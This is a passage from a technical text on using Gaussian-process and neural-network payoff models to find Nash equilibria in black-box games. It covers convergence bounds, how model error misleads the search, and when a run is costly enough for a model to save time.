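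How fast such bounds tighten depends on the maximum information gain, which is the most information that $T$ runs can provide about a function with the given kernel. For the single-player problem, Niranjan Srinivas and colleagues proved in 2012 that the average loss falls roughly as the square root of the ratio of this gain to $T$. For the smooth kernel above, the gain grows as $(\log T)^{d+1}$ in $d$ dimensions. Ignoring constants, a bound of this form becomes informative after about 90 runs for $d=2$, but only after about $2.5\times10^{13}$ for $d=8$. The experiments in eight dimensions succeeded with fewer than 100 runs because their cost functions were far simpler than the worst case.

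*No-Regret Learning of Nash Equilibrium for Black-Box Games via Gaussian Processes* (Han, Zhang and Chen, 2024) also proves a convergence rate. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Nash* (2025) is about finding pure equilibria using simulators with versions that take more or less computation.

Mixed equilibria are harder for these methods because their selection rules score single profiles, and a mixed equilibrium is usually spread over several. Tay and colleagues extended their theory to mixed equilibria, but only for games with finitely many actions. In a continuous-action game, a solver can still fit a model of the payoffs and then apply a grid or the double oracle method to the fitted game. In the pursuit game, six exact runs determine the quadratic payoff, and the solver can then compute the mixed equilibrium without another run. When the payoffs are more complicated, the difficult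 part is choosing the runs well.

### How a model misleads the search

If the fitted payoffs are off by at most $\delta$, an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the fitted game is an $(\varepsilon+2\delta)$-equilibrium of the real one, as with a sampled payoff table. Suppose the model of the pursuit game underestimates player 1's payoff by 0.4 at every negative action and is otherwise exact. In the fitted game's equilibrium, player 2 plays 0.1 and player 1 plays $1$ with probability 0.55. In the real game, player 1 could then gain 0.22 by always playing $-1$, which is within the limit of $2\delta = 0.8$.

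Fitting does not provide such a $\delta$, because it minimises the average error over past plays, not the largest error anywhere. Searching for the best deviation makes this worse, because it tends to select actions whose payoffs the model overestimates. In the earlier example of a bidder with value 0.8 whose rival always bids 0.5, suppose the solver has tried three bids, earning 0 at 0.45, 0.25 at 0.55 and 0 at 0.8. The parabola through these points peaks at a bid of 0.625 with a predicted payoff of 0.31, but the true payoff there is 0.175.

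A run at 0.625 would expose this error, so a solver should keep running the profiles it proposes and refitting the model, as DeepFP does. Underestimates are harder to correct, because the search avoids those actions and never collects the data that would reveal the error. Selection rules therefore reserve some runs for uncertain regions.

Jumps also make the error bars unreliable. The variance $\sigma^2(x)$ depends on the locations of the runs but not on their payoffs, so for a fixed kernel the stated uncertainty next to a jump is the same as in a flat region. Methods that follow the model's gradient face a further problem, because a small error in the payoffs can come with a large error in the slope. For example, an error of $0.01\sin(500x)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 5.

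Each run is less informative in high dimensions because points are farther apart. The average squared distance between two random points in a unit cube is $d/6$, so a kernel with a length scale of 0.5 gives points separated by that squared distance a correlation of 0.51 in two dimensions and 0.005 in sixteen.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues warn that choosing the final profile is also prone to over-fitting, much like taking the maximum of noisy averages. Fresh runs of the final candidates reduce the bias here too.

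### When a run is expensive enough

Suppose a solver needs $R_0$ runs without a model and $R_1$ with one, and that fitting and searching the model take $H$ seconds in total. The model saves time if one run takes longer than

$$\frac{H}{R_0-R_1}\ \text{seconds}.$$

Picheny and colleagues report 4 to 82 seconds of computation per step on a laptop. In eight dimensions, choosing the most likely equilibrium took at most 15 steps of 13 seconds each and avoided about 2,900 runs, so the model saves time overall if a run takes more than 0.07 seconds. In sixteen dimensions, the slower rule took up to 72 steps of 82 seconds each, which raises that threshold to about 1.2 seconds.

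Parallel computing raises the threshold further. If the fixed-point method could keep 100 machines busy, its 3,000 runs would take as long as 30 runs in a row. The model-based search can run its 80 starting profiles at once, but it must run the next 15 one after another. The threshold is then about 14 seconds.

Fitting a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs, which usually limits it to a few thousand runs. For DeepFP's 40,000 games, the matrix $K$ alone would take up 13 gigabytes. A neural network avoids both problems. DeepFP took about 0.06 seconds per round in the forest game, including the defender's search, so if it needs a tenth as many runs as a model-free method, it is faster overall when each run takes more than roughly 0.006 seconds. In the auctions of Heidekrüger and colleagues, a graphics processor simulated each auction in less than 20 billionths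 of a second, so a payoff model would have slowed the solver down.

If a run takes an hour, a model may be the only option, but checking the result with more runs is also slow. With only 200 runs available, a certificate that needs 41,500 runs per deviation is impossible. The only check left is the model's own confidence bound, which is valid only if the kernel suits the game.
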